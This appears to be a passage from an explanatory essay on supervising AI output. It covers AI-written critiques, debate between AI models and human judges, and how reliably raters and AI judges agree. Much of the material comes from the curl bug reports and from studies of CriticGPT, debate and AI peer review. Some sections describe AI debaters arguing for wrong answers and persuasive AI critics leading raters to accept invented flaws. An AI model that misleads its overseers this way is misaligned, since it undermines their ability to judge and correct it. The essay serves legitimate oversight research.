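An AI system's verdict is no substitute for this work. *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes Stenberg as saying that a scan with Anthropic's Mythos model listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The maintainers accepted one, which was of low severity.

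But some AI-assisted reports have been worth a lot of checking. Aisle's work has led to 35 published vulnerabilities in curl, more than any other group or person has found. On September 15, 2026, an Anthropic researcher using OSS Scanner reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The curl team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the release would also fix 21 less serious ones. Before this, curl had published only two high-severity vulnerabilities since 2021. An average value per report hides cases like this, and a rule that dismissed every report unlikely to be right would eventually dismiss one of them.

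The maintainers tried limiting reports by accepting none in July 2026. They used the time to review proposed features, improve the documentation and rest. Stenberg thought this was possibly their best decision in a long while, though he could not yet know whether attackers had benefited.

Since October 26 they have also sorted reports by possible harm. Serious claims stay private, and all others go to a public list where anyone can comment. Over the past few years, the team could quickly place more than 90% of submissions below high severity. The team can use this first verdict to decide which claims are urgent, but not whether they are true. Stenberg expects the public list to spread the work among more people without reducing the amount per report. The total may even increase, because volunteers have to learn their way around hundreds of thousands of lines of code before they can help judge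 a claim.

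## Helping raters with AI-written critiques and debate

An outside rater, such as a volunteer who has to learn curl before judging a report, could ask an AI model to do some of the reading. An AI critic can search the work and point to the lines that matter. If the rater doubts the critic, a second AI can argue against it.

The simplest form of this help is critique-assisted rating, in which a person scores an artifact after reading an AI's critique of it. The critique can help at every step, but it can also cause errors that an unaided rater would not have made:

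| Step | How the critique can help | New error it can cause |
|---|---|---|
| The rater reads the artifact | It tells the rater where to look | The rater skims the parts it doesn't mention |
| The rater reads the critique | It reports flaws the rater would have missed | It reports flaws that don't exist |
| The rater accepts or rejects each claim | A quotation or a failing input makes the check quicker | The rater accepts a false claim because it sounds expert |
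| The rater scores the artifact | The score reflects more of the real flaws | Good work gets a low score for an imaginary flaw |

### Checking summaries against the source

In the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues, which produced the figure of 50% more flaws, raters had a passage of very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words, a summary of one aspect of it, and as much time as they needed. Assisted raters also saw up to eight AI critiques, sorted by how helpful the model estimated each one to be. They could click a button to copy a critique into their list of flaws, then edit it. Raters also scored the summary from 1 to 7.

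Raters found something to criticise in 78% of the model-written summaries when they had AI-written critiques, compared with 54% without them, and the average score they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9. Most of the additional flaws were minor, and the largest increase was in complaints about omissions. Raters edited only 15% of the critiques they copied, which could mean that the critiques were good or that the raters were not reading them closely.

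To find out which, the researchers had people write misleading summaries, each with a deliberate flaw that was hard to spot. The writers then went through the raters' lists. Raters with help had found the deliberate flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those without. The writers considered 71% of the criticisms from assisted raters valid, and 73% of those from unassisted raters, so precision hardly changed. (The writers were judging criticism of their own work, but they had less reason than most authors to defend it.)

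The number of false criticisms still rose, because assisted raters made more criticisms. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary. Precision was 73% without assistance and 71% with it, which implies that invalid criticisms rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. If raters take off a point for every flaw they list, a summary will lose more points for nonexistent flaws when raters have help, even though they are no more easily misled about any single claim.

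Raters could check the critiques because they had the passage. In an example from the paper, the passage is a tribute to a king that ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". The summary gives the setting as a medieval kingdom, and a critic objects that it should mention that the setting is a video game. A rater can confirm this by reading the last line of the passage. The task was to summarise the story's setting, so the rater also knows what to judge the summary on. Someone with only the summary and the critique would have to trust the critic.

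The researchers told raters to read only as much of the passage as they needed, so a critique could save them reading time, and they could still look up anything they wanted in the passage. But few real artifacts come with all their context in 3,000 words.

### Second opinions on "flawless" answers

McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT review ChatGPT answers that one contractor had rated "flawless", mostly on subjects other than code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor looked at the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate test without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

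Contractors with critiques saw only answers that CriticGPT had flagged, which were probably worse than average, so we can't conclude that critiques helped people notice four times as many bad answers.

Some invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers have a serious problem that any second contractor would notice, and that CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including all 60. Contractors who ignored the critiques would still mark down 60 of the 250, or 24%. CriticGPT would have identified which answers to recheck without improving anyone's judgment of them.

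The new verdicts could also be wrong. A contractor who reads that an answer contains a serious error may lower the rating because the critique is persuasive, and the researchers had no ground truth for these answers. To separate the explanations, they would have needed another group to rerate the flagged answers without critiques, and a reliable way to establish which answers were flawed. In the other 76% of cases, the contractors did not lower the rating substantially, but we can't tell from the figures whether they correctly rejected a mistaken critique, considered the problem minor, or overlooked a real one.

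The selection is useful in itself to a company deciding which old labels to recheck, because its raters can focus on the answers most likely to need a new label.

### Contractors who edit the critic's work

In another experiment in the same paper, contractors wrote critiques of code starting from a draft by CriticGPT. They could keep, change or delete its comments and add their own. Deleting a comment means judging it wrong or too petty to mention, so this experiment comes closer than the recheck to showing how well people judge individual claims. The conditions favored good judgment, since contractors reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took around fifty minutes per critique, and could run the code and consult manuals.

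Contractors often deleted comments but added them less often. The resulting critiques were more comprehensive than those contractors wrote alone. They contained fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the contractors' unaided ones. The contractors evidently recognised some of the false claims but left others in.

The contractors' corrections did not make CriticGPT's critiques more popular. On code with bugs that people had already caught, other contractors preferred the edited critiques to unaided human ones 60% of the time and the unedited critiques 63% of the time, about the same given the uncertainty in both figures. A developer who looked only at such preferences would see no benefit from fifty minutes of human checking, even though it had removed false claims.

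The raters who counted the invented bugs came from the same pool of contractors, so a false claim convincing enough to fool most of them would not have been counted.

### Two contest programs and twenty minutes

The same researchers also tested whether critiques help people reach a verdict that a computer can confirm. They collected pairs of programs written for difficult programming contests. In each pair, one program passed all the tests and the other failed. Contractors saw both programs with an AI critique of each, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. The critiques did not significantly improve their accuracy. Contractors became much less accurate as the problems got harder, whether or not they had critiques.

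McAleese and colleagues suspect that they used far more computing power on the programs than on the critiques. They had to run ChatGPT many times to get correct solutions to such hard problems, but they generated only one critique per program. Their critic, an early version without the search method they later added, could not spot the bugs. If this explanation is right, the contractors had nothing useful to confirm, and a stronger critic could succeed where this one failed.

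The explanation is plausible but untested, and the test conditions may also have contributed. If a critique had named an input that broke the program, contractors in the test would have had to trace the calculation by hand, while the contractors who edited critiques could run the program. Because each program came with its own critique, a false alarm about the correct program could also cancel out a good criticism of the faulty one. The researchers didn't repeat the test with code execution, so we can't tell how much of the failure was due to the critic.

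### Showing the evidence and hiding the verdict

A critique usually combines evidence, an argument and a verdict, and some of these help the rater more than others. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, separated them in a fact-checking task at Google DeepMind. Their AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and decided whether a sentence was accurate. Different groups of raters saw different parts of its output.

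The researchers were most interested in 280 sentences the AI was unsure about. The AI was right about 60% of them, while individual raters working alone were right about 69%. Raters who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations reached 73%. No other version of the AI's help produced a significant improvement.

Separating the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong shows why. When the AI was right, raters who saw its quotations, reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate, compared with 71% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they did significantly worse than unaided raters, who were 62% accurate, even though the display included a warning that the AI could be mistaken. Raters who saw only the quotations and search results were more accurate than unaided raters when the AI was right (79%) and no less accurate when it was wrong (64%).

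*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns of this danger, saying that a rater who is "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. For critiques, the equivalent of the successful version would show the rater the claim and the lines it refers to, but withhold the critic's reasoning and confidence until the rater has recorded a verdict. Jain and colleagues tested only fact-checking, where a quotation often settles the question, so this approach might work less well for code or research designs.

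The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, raters from the same pool working unaided were 83% accurate on the full set of sentences, up from 75%. Showing them the quotations no longer helped, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than working alone. A company that tests an AI assistant on new raters should therefore test it again once the raters have experience.

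### Adding an AI that argues back

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, point out that a critique can be hard to evaluate, and that a critique of the critique may then help. This is the idea behind debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. In a dispute about a critique, one AI would argue that the flaw is real and the other that it isn't. The proposal assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which would make telling the truth the best way to win.

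The first experiments with human judges were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of around 5,000 words. One group had only the story, a second also had short extracts that writers had selected to support each of two answers, and a third had the extracts and the writers' arguments. People did best with the extracts and no arguments.

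The researchers thought the arguments might have failed because the writers had not responded to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added rebuttals and extended the time limit to five minutes, but this still did not help.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, then made an important change by preventing judges from opening the story. The judges saw only the arguments and short quotations that the debaters chose to reveal, and software confirmed that each quotation came from the story. The debaters were people, many of them from New York University's debate team. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Khan and colleagues used a similar design with AI debaters.

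More recent studies have chosen questions on which people already have opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge factual claims about the disease. The AI debaters had scientific sources and cited them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic airliners, and arranged for about half the judges to start with a false general belief about the topic. The debaters in this study knew more than the judges but had no source that was hidden from them.

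The table gives the share of correct answers by human judges:

| Experiment | What judges could read besides the arguments | Without or before any arguments | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, with rebuttals | The story for up to five minutes, and selected extracts | 74.8% | – | 72.2% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Verified quotations | About 50% (guessing) | 74% | 84% |
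| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters | Verified quotations | About 50% (guessing) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | Verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sources as the AIs cited them | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Carro and colleagues | Nothing | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

Judges did nine or ten points better with a debate than with a single adviser in four of the five comparisons. The exception is the comparison with GPT-4 debaters, who quoted far less useful evidence than the human debaters and kept repeating quotations, so having an opponent added little.

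But the single adviser is a weak baseline because, unlike a real critic, it has to argue for the wrong side half the time. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that forcing an adviser to defend an answer it would not have chosen can make the comparison artificially easy for debate. It also reports that debate's advantage over an adviser was smaller in mathematics, coding and logic than in the experiments with hidden stories.

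The early failures had a tougher comparison, because judges without arguments still had the extracts. Michael and colleagues did not test judges with the quotations alone, so some of debate's success may come from the quotations rather than the arguing. The fact-checking experiment supports this suspicion. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters two AI analyses arguing for opposite verdicts, and these raters did no better than unaided ones. They may have ignored both analyses.

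A better reason to prefer debate is that it may help judges become more accurate as AI becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues made AI advisers and debaters more persuasive by selecting the most convincing of several arguments each time, and used another AI model as the judge. The judge became less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive, but more accurate when the debaters were, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent. If this also holds for human judges and other subjects, training critics to win debates would be safer than training them to win approval on their own.

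Having several people judge the same debate may help too. When Carro and colleagues combined the votes of small groups, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further. Results with AI judges varied by model. Debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85% to 90% but lowered that of the small open model Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%.

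### How a hidden story resembles unfamiliar work

A judge who has not read the story is much like an outside rater with an unfamiliar program. The debaters know the whole text, while the judge has no time to learn it and depends on what they choose to show. General knowledge helps little because the stories are fiction, just as experience with other programs doesn't tell a rater what is in another file of this one. In debates between people, judges saw about 3.5% of the story on average, yet their accuracy came within nine percentage points of 92.5%, which the researchers estimated was the highest achievable. This result is encouraging for overseeing work that is too large to read.

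In other ways the setting is much easier than real work. Everything needed to answer the question is in one short text, and both debaters have read it. The software check on quotations settles many disputes about observations before the judge considers them. The researchers also kept only questions on which everyone who had read the story without a time limit chose the same answer. The judge therefore knows that there is a right answer and that "right" means the option the question's author marked as correct, so nobody has to decide what the story was for.

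Khan and colleagues acknowledge how much depends on the quotation check. Without it, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is right, and the judge would have no way to tell. They also expect AI models to know things from their training that no tool can easily confirm.

### When an opponent can supply the missing context

These results suggest a serious objection to the claim that outside raters need their own context. A good critic would quote the deciding fact, and an opposing critic would quote whatever the first one left out. The rater would then need to read only the few passages that settle the dispute.

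This could work well for the function that divides a customer's spending by the number of orders. If a critic claims that it will crash, the opponent can quote the line in another file that skips customers without orders, and the rater can open the file to check that the line is there. The rater can't search the whole program for other code that calls the function, but the critic has a strong incentive to quote any that exists. If the critic quotes nothing, that is some evidence that the opponent is right.

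Michael and colleagues saw judges rely on this kind of silence. Judges were more accurate with debaters than with a single adviser, even though the debaters quoted less of the story. The researchers attribute this to a claim becoming more believable when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it. With a single adviser, the judge had to draw out the truth alone. In 52% of the cases where the adviser led the judge to the wrong answer, the judge had failed to extract key evidence that the adviser was hiding.

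An opponent's silence is weak evidence if the opponent has not searched well. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed, although the story was short enough to read in half an hour. An AI searching a large code base can overlook more. Two debaters built on the same model may also overlook the same things. If a critic can't find the bug in a contest program, a copy of that critic probably won't either, and the rater will hear a debate about something else.

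The rater also has to notice and understand the deciding fact. Of the debates that judges got wrong, they missed a clear argument by the honest debater in 38%, and in 25% they stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. More rounds or stricter rules would prevent some of these errors, but wouldn't help a rater who reads the quoted line and can't tell what it does.

In a debate, an opposing AI makes up for the rater's missing context if the rater can open the source containing the deciding fact, at least one of the AIs finds that fact and has a reason to mention it, and the rater understands it immediately. Many disputes about whether a program crashes could meet these conditions.

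### Choosing whom to believe

Debate can't settle the dispute about read-only access in the "/safedir" function if nobody has written down what the program is for. One AI can argue that the function serves documents to visitors, and the other that it belongs to a text editor. Both descriptions fit the code, and neither debater can quote anything that rules out the other's description, so the rater can only pick the more plausible story or the more convincing speaker.

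The experiment by Carro and colleagues is the closest to this situation, because its judges had no text against which to check the arguments. Debate improved their accuracy, but only to 58%, where chance is 50%. Judges in the hidden-story experiments reached 84% and 88%. The comparison is rough, because the questions and the judges' starting beliefs also differed, but we would expect this gap if much of debate's benefit comes from quotations that judges can check.

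People who can't check a claim are easily swayed toward either a right or a wrong answer. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, when a single adviser correctly contradicted a judge, the judge ended up with the right answer in 75% of sessions. When the adviser contradicted a judge who was right, the judge kept the right answer in only 49%. A rater who correctly doubts a critique at first could lose that doubt just as easily.

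If a critic is usually right, questioning it carefully can even lead to worse answers than trusting it blindly. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that they knew was right most of the time. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants got 55% right on their own and 71% after talking to the model, so they would have done better by copying its answers.

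Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them less inclined to follow the model and more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. But their overall accuracy did not improve significantly, so the opposing argument mostly replaced one kind of mistake with another. In a second study by the same researchers, people checked an AI's answers by searching the web and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

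A label is more useful to an overseer when the rater opened the file and found the deciding line than when the rater found the critic more convincing. The two labels look identical unless raters record how they reached their verdicts. They could do this on a simple form, naming the passage or test that settled the matter or writing "none". A rater who writes "none" may still have learned from the debate what to ask whoever ordered the program.

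## Measuring how far raters' verdicts can be trusted

A rater who names the line that decided their verdict may still have misread it. The usual way to find out how often this happens is to have a second person judge the same claim independently. When the two verdicts conflict, at least one is wrong, unless the question has no single right answer.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually large study of this kind, in which 45 scientists judged 2,960 separate criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. People wrote some of the criticisms, and AI models wrote the rest.

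### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

For each paper, the researchers took up to three of the journal's first-round reviews and split them into individual criticisms. They also had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro review the same early manuscript. The models could read the supplementary files and source code and search the web, except for the publishers' sites, where they might have found the published paper or its reviews.

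The scientists, about half of them faculty members, chose papers from their own subfields that they felt qualified to judge. They spent 469 hours on the task. Some papers had two raters, so this comes to about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the paper. The scientists received written guidelines but no training session, and they knew which reviews came from AI.

They answered up to three questions about each criticism:

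1. Correctness: is the main point correct and clearly stated? A rater with even a slight doubt had to choose "not correct".
2. Significance, only for correct criticisms: is the point significant (2), marginally significant, such as a typo (1), or so minor that the reviewer should have left it out (0)?
3. Evidence, only for correct criticisms that scored at least 1 for significance: does the reviewer support the point sufficiently?

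The question about correctness covers both truth and clarity, so raters can mark a criticism incorrect when it identifies a real flaw but describes it vaguely. The share of criticisms marked "correct" is therefore only a rough measure of a reviewer's precision.

The table gives averages across papers. "Full marks" means a criticism was correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence. After rating a paper's criticisms, each scientist also picked the best and worst of that paper's human reviewers.

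| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Full marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more important. GPT-5.2 received full marks more often than the best human, and the difference was statistically significant. The other two models were about level with the best human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged GPT-5.2's to be at least as good as the best human review 48.6% of the time.

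Picking the best human after rating everyone's criticisms biases the comparison toward the humans. The limit of five criticisms per AI review probably favors the models on significance, because they were told to report only significant problems, while the human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, many of them minor. A person who had to pick five would probably also leave out the typos, though Kim and colleagues regard the limit as a stricter test for the AI models.

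About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review of the same paper. The scientists rated 82% of these correct, compared with 84% of those a human had also raised. A developer who counted every unmatched criticism as wrong would therefore badly underestimate the models' precision.

### Where the AI reviewers went wrong

The scientists also wrote comments, 260 of which described a weakness of the AI reviews. Kim and colleagues sorted these into 16 kinds. The most common, with 54 comments, was ignorance of a field's norms. The scientists also objected to excessive or irrelevant demands (46 comments) and to claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37). Others complained that the three models repeated one another (28) and that reviews were vague or long-winded (24).

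In one case, GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The scientist who rated this criticism agreed that the information was missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN, the laboratory where the experiment took place, keeps that information internally and doesn't expect authors to publish it. A rater from another field would probably have upheld the criticism, since the information was missing and authors in many fields are expected to share it.

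The rubric is unclear about how to record this verdict. One physicist might mark the criticism "not correct", because nothing is wrong by the field's standards. Another might mark it "correct" and then "not significant". They would count as disagreeing about correctness even though they agree about the paper.

Other mistakes were easier to settle. Claude Opus 4.5 claimed that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models. The rater pointed to lines 489 to 496 of the manuscript, which describe the correction. Anyone who found those lines could reject the claim, but the manuscripts averaged almost 9,000 words, and most came with supplementary files.

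### Two measures of the same agreement

For 27 of the papers, two scientists independently rated every criticism, 908 in total. They gave the same verdict on correctness in 85.8% of cases. But two raters who accept nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither reads the paper. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this with the same formula:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

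For these 908 criticisms, kappa is 0.28 and AC1 is 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. On the scale Kim and colleagues use, 0.28 is "fair" and 0.82 is "almost perfect".

The two measures differ only in how they define chance. Kappa imagines that both raters hand out verdicts at random, each at their usual rate. If each rejects a share *q* of the criticisms, they will both reject *q*² of them and both accept (1 − *q*)². The main results don't include *q*, but we can derive it by assuming that both raters rejected criticisms equally often:

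1. Observed agreement of 0.858 and a kappa of 0.28 imply a chance agreement of 0.803.
2. Solving *q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.803 gives *q* = 0.111, so each rater called about 11% of the criticisms incorrect.
3. The raters disagreed on 14.2% of the criticisms. In half of these cases, or 7.1% of the total, a given rater was the one who rejected the criticism.
4. That leaves 11.1% − 7.1% = 4.0% that both raters rejected.

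When one expert accepted a criticism, the other agreed 92% of the time, but when one rejected a criticism, the other agreed only 36% of the time (4.0 ÷ 11.1).

The 36% figure is derived and does not appear in the paper, but counts in the appendix confirm it. Both experts accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms, both rejected 36 (4.0%), and they split on 129. That makes 201 rejections in total (36 + 36 + 129), and in 72 of these, or 36%, the other expert had also rejected the criticism. This is an average over both raters, so it holds even if one was harsher than the other.

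AC1 is based on the assumption that raters guess only on the criticisms they find hard, and that there are few of these when one verdict dominates. With two possible verdicts, its formula for chance agreement is 2 × *q* × (1 − *q*), which gives 2 × 0.111 × 0.889 = 0.197. Chance agreement is about 80% under kappa and about 20% under AC1. The observed agreement of 85.8% is barely above the first figure and far above the second.

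Kim and colleagues rely mainly on AC1 because kappa can be low despite high agreement when one verdict is rare, a problem known as the kappa paradox. AC1 is a reasonable measure of how often the experts agreed overall, but it is a poor guide to the reliability of the rare verdict, which anyone using the labels to catch false alarms depends on. The low kappa reflects a real problem here, since one expert's rejection was usually not enough to predict the other's.

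The experts agreed much more about which AI criticisms were wrong than about which human ones were. When one expert rejected an AI criticism, the other agreed 54% of the time, compared with about 20% for a human criticism. The appendix's separate figures for the two kinds of reviewer imply that both experts rejected 25 of the 340 AI criticisms and split on 42. For human criticisms, they both rejected 11 of 568 and split on 87. One possible reason for the difference is that the AI models had to state each claim separately and quote the passages it relied on, which makes a misreading easier to recognise. Human reviewers wrote more loosely, so the experts may often have differed over whether a point was clear enough to count as correct.

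The experts agreed even less about importance, giving the same level of significance to only 59.9% of the 743 criticisms that both accepted (kappa 0.31, AC1 0.44). Adding up the counts in the appendix shows that they agreed on every question for 448 of the 908 criticisms, or 49%. The AI models' advantage over the best human reviewer therefore comes mostly from the question that the experts answered least consistently. Averaging over many papers reduces the effect of individual differences in judgment, but it doesn't remove a preference that most of the raters share.

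### Agreement is not truth

Even if every disagreement contains a mistake, agreement doesn't show how many mistakes remain. Suppose all the experts are equally accurate and the two experts' errors are independent, so that one expert's mistake about a criticism doesn't make the other more likely to make it too. The counts of 743, 36 and 129 then fit very different situations.

The reviewers' true precision could be anywhere from 69% to 97% without changing the agreement figures. At the low end, 31% of the criticisms are false, and the experts never reject a true criticism but each catch only 36% of the false ones. At the high end, only 3% of the criticisms are false, and the experts never accept a false criticism but each wrongly reject 8% of the true ones. A third rater would provide enough information to choose between these possibilities, but only if the errors really were independent.

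Raters will often make the same mistakes. Two raters who see only the function that divides by the number of orders will both confirm that it can crash, because neither has seen the file that prevents this. Both may also prefer longer reviews. Specialists can share a gap in their knowledge, too. One of the scientists wrote about three criticisms by Gemini, "I am not an expert in this analysis procedure, but this critique seems reasonable". A colleague with the same training might well accept them for the same reason.

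Shared training can also determine which standard raters apply. If two particle physicists dismiss GPT-5.2's complaint about missing details, their agreement is good evidence of what physicists expect from a paper, but not evidence that an outsider could reproduce the analysis.

High agreement among AI judges doesn't establish that their verdicts are correct. Kim and colleagues had three newer AI models rate the same 908 criticisms. Any two of the models agreed on a criticism's significance 85% to 89% of the time, compared with 54% to 65% for a model and an expert. The researchers conclude that the models share a standard that doesn't fully match the experts', but they have no direct evidence about which standard is closer to the truth. *APRES* (2026) tested AI committees that accept or reject papers and found them more consistent than human committees, especially when a committee's models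 came from the same family.

A case from battery research suggests that such a shared standard can miss what specialists know. An AI reviewer objected that a paper reported Coulombic efficiencies above 100%, meaning that a battery seemed to return more charge than it received. GPT-5.4, acting as a judge, rated the objection significant because the efficiency was one of the paper's main results. Both experts rated it not significant, since battery researchers know that values slightly above 100% are a measurement artifact. Another general-purpose model could easily make the same mistake, and the two models' agreement would then look like confirmation that the objection was significant.

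### Single claims and whole papers

People might agree more readily about a single claim than about a whole piece of work, because judging the whole requires weighing many claims against each other. The best evidence on verdicts about whole works comes from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, which has twice had two independent committees review the same papers. In 2014, the committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of 166 papers (25.9%).

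Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, report the larger experiment of 2021. The organisers secretly duplicated 10% of the submissions and gave each copy its own reviewers and chairs. The two committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 (23.0%) of the 882 papers still under review when authors received their first reviews. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same overall rate, would have disagreed about 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected about half (50.6%).

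The committees also flagged papers that raised ethical concerns. One set of committees flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. The table compares these decisions with the experts' verdicts on single criticisms. The kappa and AC1 values for the committees follow from the published counts, with 882 papers as the total for the ethics flags.

| | Is this criticism correct? | Should we accept this paper? | Does this paper need an ethics review? |
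|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer verdict | "Not correct" (11%) | "Accept" (23%) | "Yes" (3%) |
| Raw agreement | 85.8% | 77.0% | 95.6% |
| Kappa | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.11 |
| AC1 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| How often the other side agreed with the rarer verdict | 36% | 49% | 13% |

By raw agreement or AC1, the ethics flags look most reliable, followed by single criticisms and then decisions on papers. Kappa and the last row reverse this order. A company that wanted to show its raters were consistent could choose whichever measure looked better, so anyone publishing agreement figures should give the underlying counts.

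Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out that authors withdrew 118 of the 882 papers after seeing their first reviews. These papers count as agreement although neither committee reached a decision on them. Without them, the committees disagreed about 26.6% of papers, and kappa falls to 0.31, almost the same as for single criticisms.

These figures therefore don't show that people judge single claims more consistently. They don't show that people judge them less consistently either, because a committee's verdict combines the opinions of several reviewers and a chair, who could discuss the paper and read the authors' reply, while the experts in the *Nature* study worked alone. Individual reviewers of whole papers do agree less than committees. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that, in reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, when one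 reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the inconsistency arises because different people often scored the two papers.

The reasons for disagreement probably also differ. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the chairs about papers on which their committees had disagreed. In 48% of responses, the chair said the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair thought the other committee was right. Some committees had found an incorrect proof or a methodological flaw that the other had missed. A committee can show the other a flaw like that, but it can't settle how exciting a paper is by pointing to a line.

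The conference organisers had to do something similar when only one committee accepted a paper. They accepted the paper unless the other committee had found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors could not easily fix. They rejected four papers on these grounds. For two others, the committees also disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal, so the organisers accepted the papers on conditions that both committees set.

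Reviewers can also agree about a whole paper while disagreeing about its flaws. In the *Nature* study, only about 26% of one human reviewer's criticisms had a counterpart in another's review of the same paper. If two reviewers both recommend rejection but object to entirely different things, their matching verdicts are no evidence that any particular criticism is correct.

### How rater error distorts a critic's score

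Developers often measure a critic's precision by counting how many of its claims raters accept. Suppose that raters accept 95% of true claims but also 50% of false ones. A critic whose claims are true 80% of the time will appear to have a precision of

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.86, or 86%.

For a critic whose true precision is 70%, the result is

0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.815, or 81.5%.

Both critics look better than they are, and even a critic that was always wrong would score 50%. The gap between the two shrinks from 10 points to 4.5, which a developer could easily miss in a small test.

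These invented rates are not far from those of a real judge. When GPT-5.4 rated the criticisms in the *Nature* study, it accepted 94% of the 743 that both experts had accepted and 36% (13 of 36) of those that both had rejected. This treats the experts' shared verdict as the truth. According to Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.4 tended to accept false claims without checking them against the paper when they used precise technical language.

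Medical screening has the same problem, because a test that misses some patients and alarms some healthy people gives the wrong figure for how common a disease is. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described a correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges. For critiques, it is

true precision = (apparent precision + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

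Sensitivity is the share of true claims that raters accept, here 0.95. Specificity is the share of false claims that they reject, here 0.50. For the better critic, this gives

(0.86 + 0.50 − 1) ÷ (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.36 ÷ 0.45 = 0.80,

which is its true precision. The same calculation turns the other critic's 81.5% back into 70%.

Kim and colleagues used the correction to estimate how often two reviewers make the same criticism. They had GPT-5.4 compare pairs of criticisms, and it classified 6.0% of the pairs from different human reviewers as the same. But in a test on pairs that the researchers had compared by hand, it wrongly classified 3 of the 94 pairs of differing criticisms (3.2%) as the same. Such mistakes could account for about half of the 6.0%. The corrected figure is 3.4%, with an uncertainty range of 0% to 7.7%.

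### What the correction needs

Developers need both error rates for the same kind of judgment they want to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined an AI judge that looks for defects in AI agents' work, warns against combining a sensitivity measured for kinds of defect with a score that counts single steps. Similarly, developers can't use a rater's accuracy on whole reviews to correct a score based on single claims. In one of the paper's batches, the judge reported no defects, although people confirmed 23. The correction couldn't help there because it only rescales what the judge reports.

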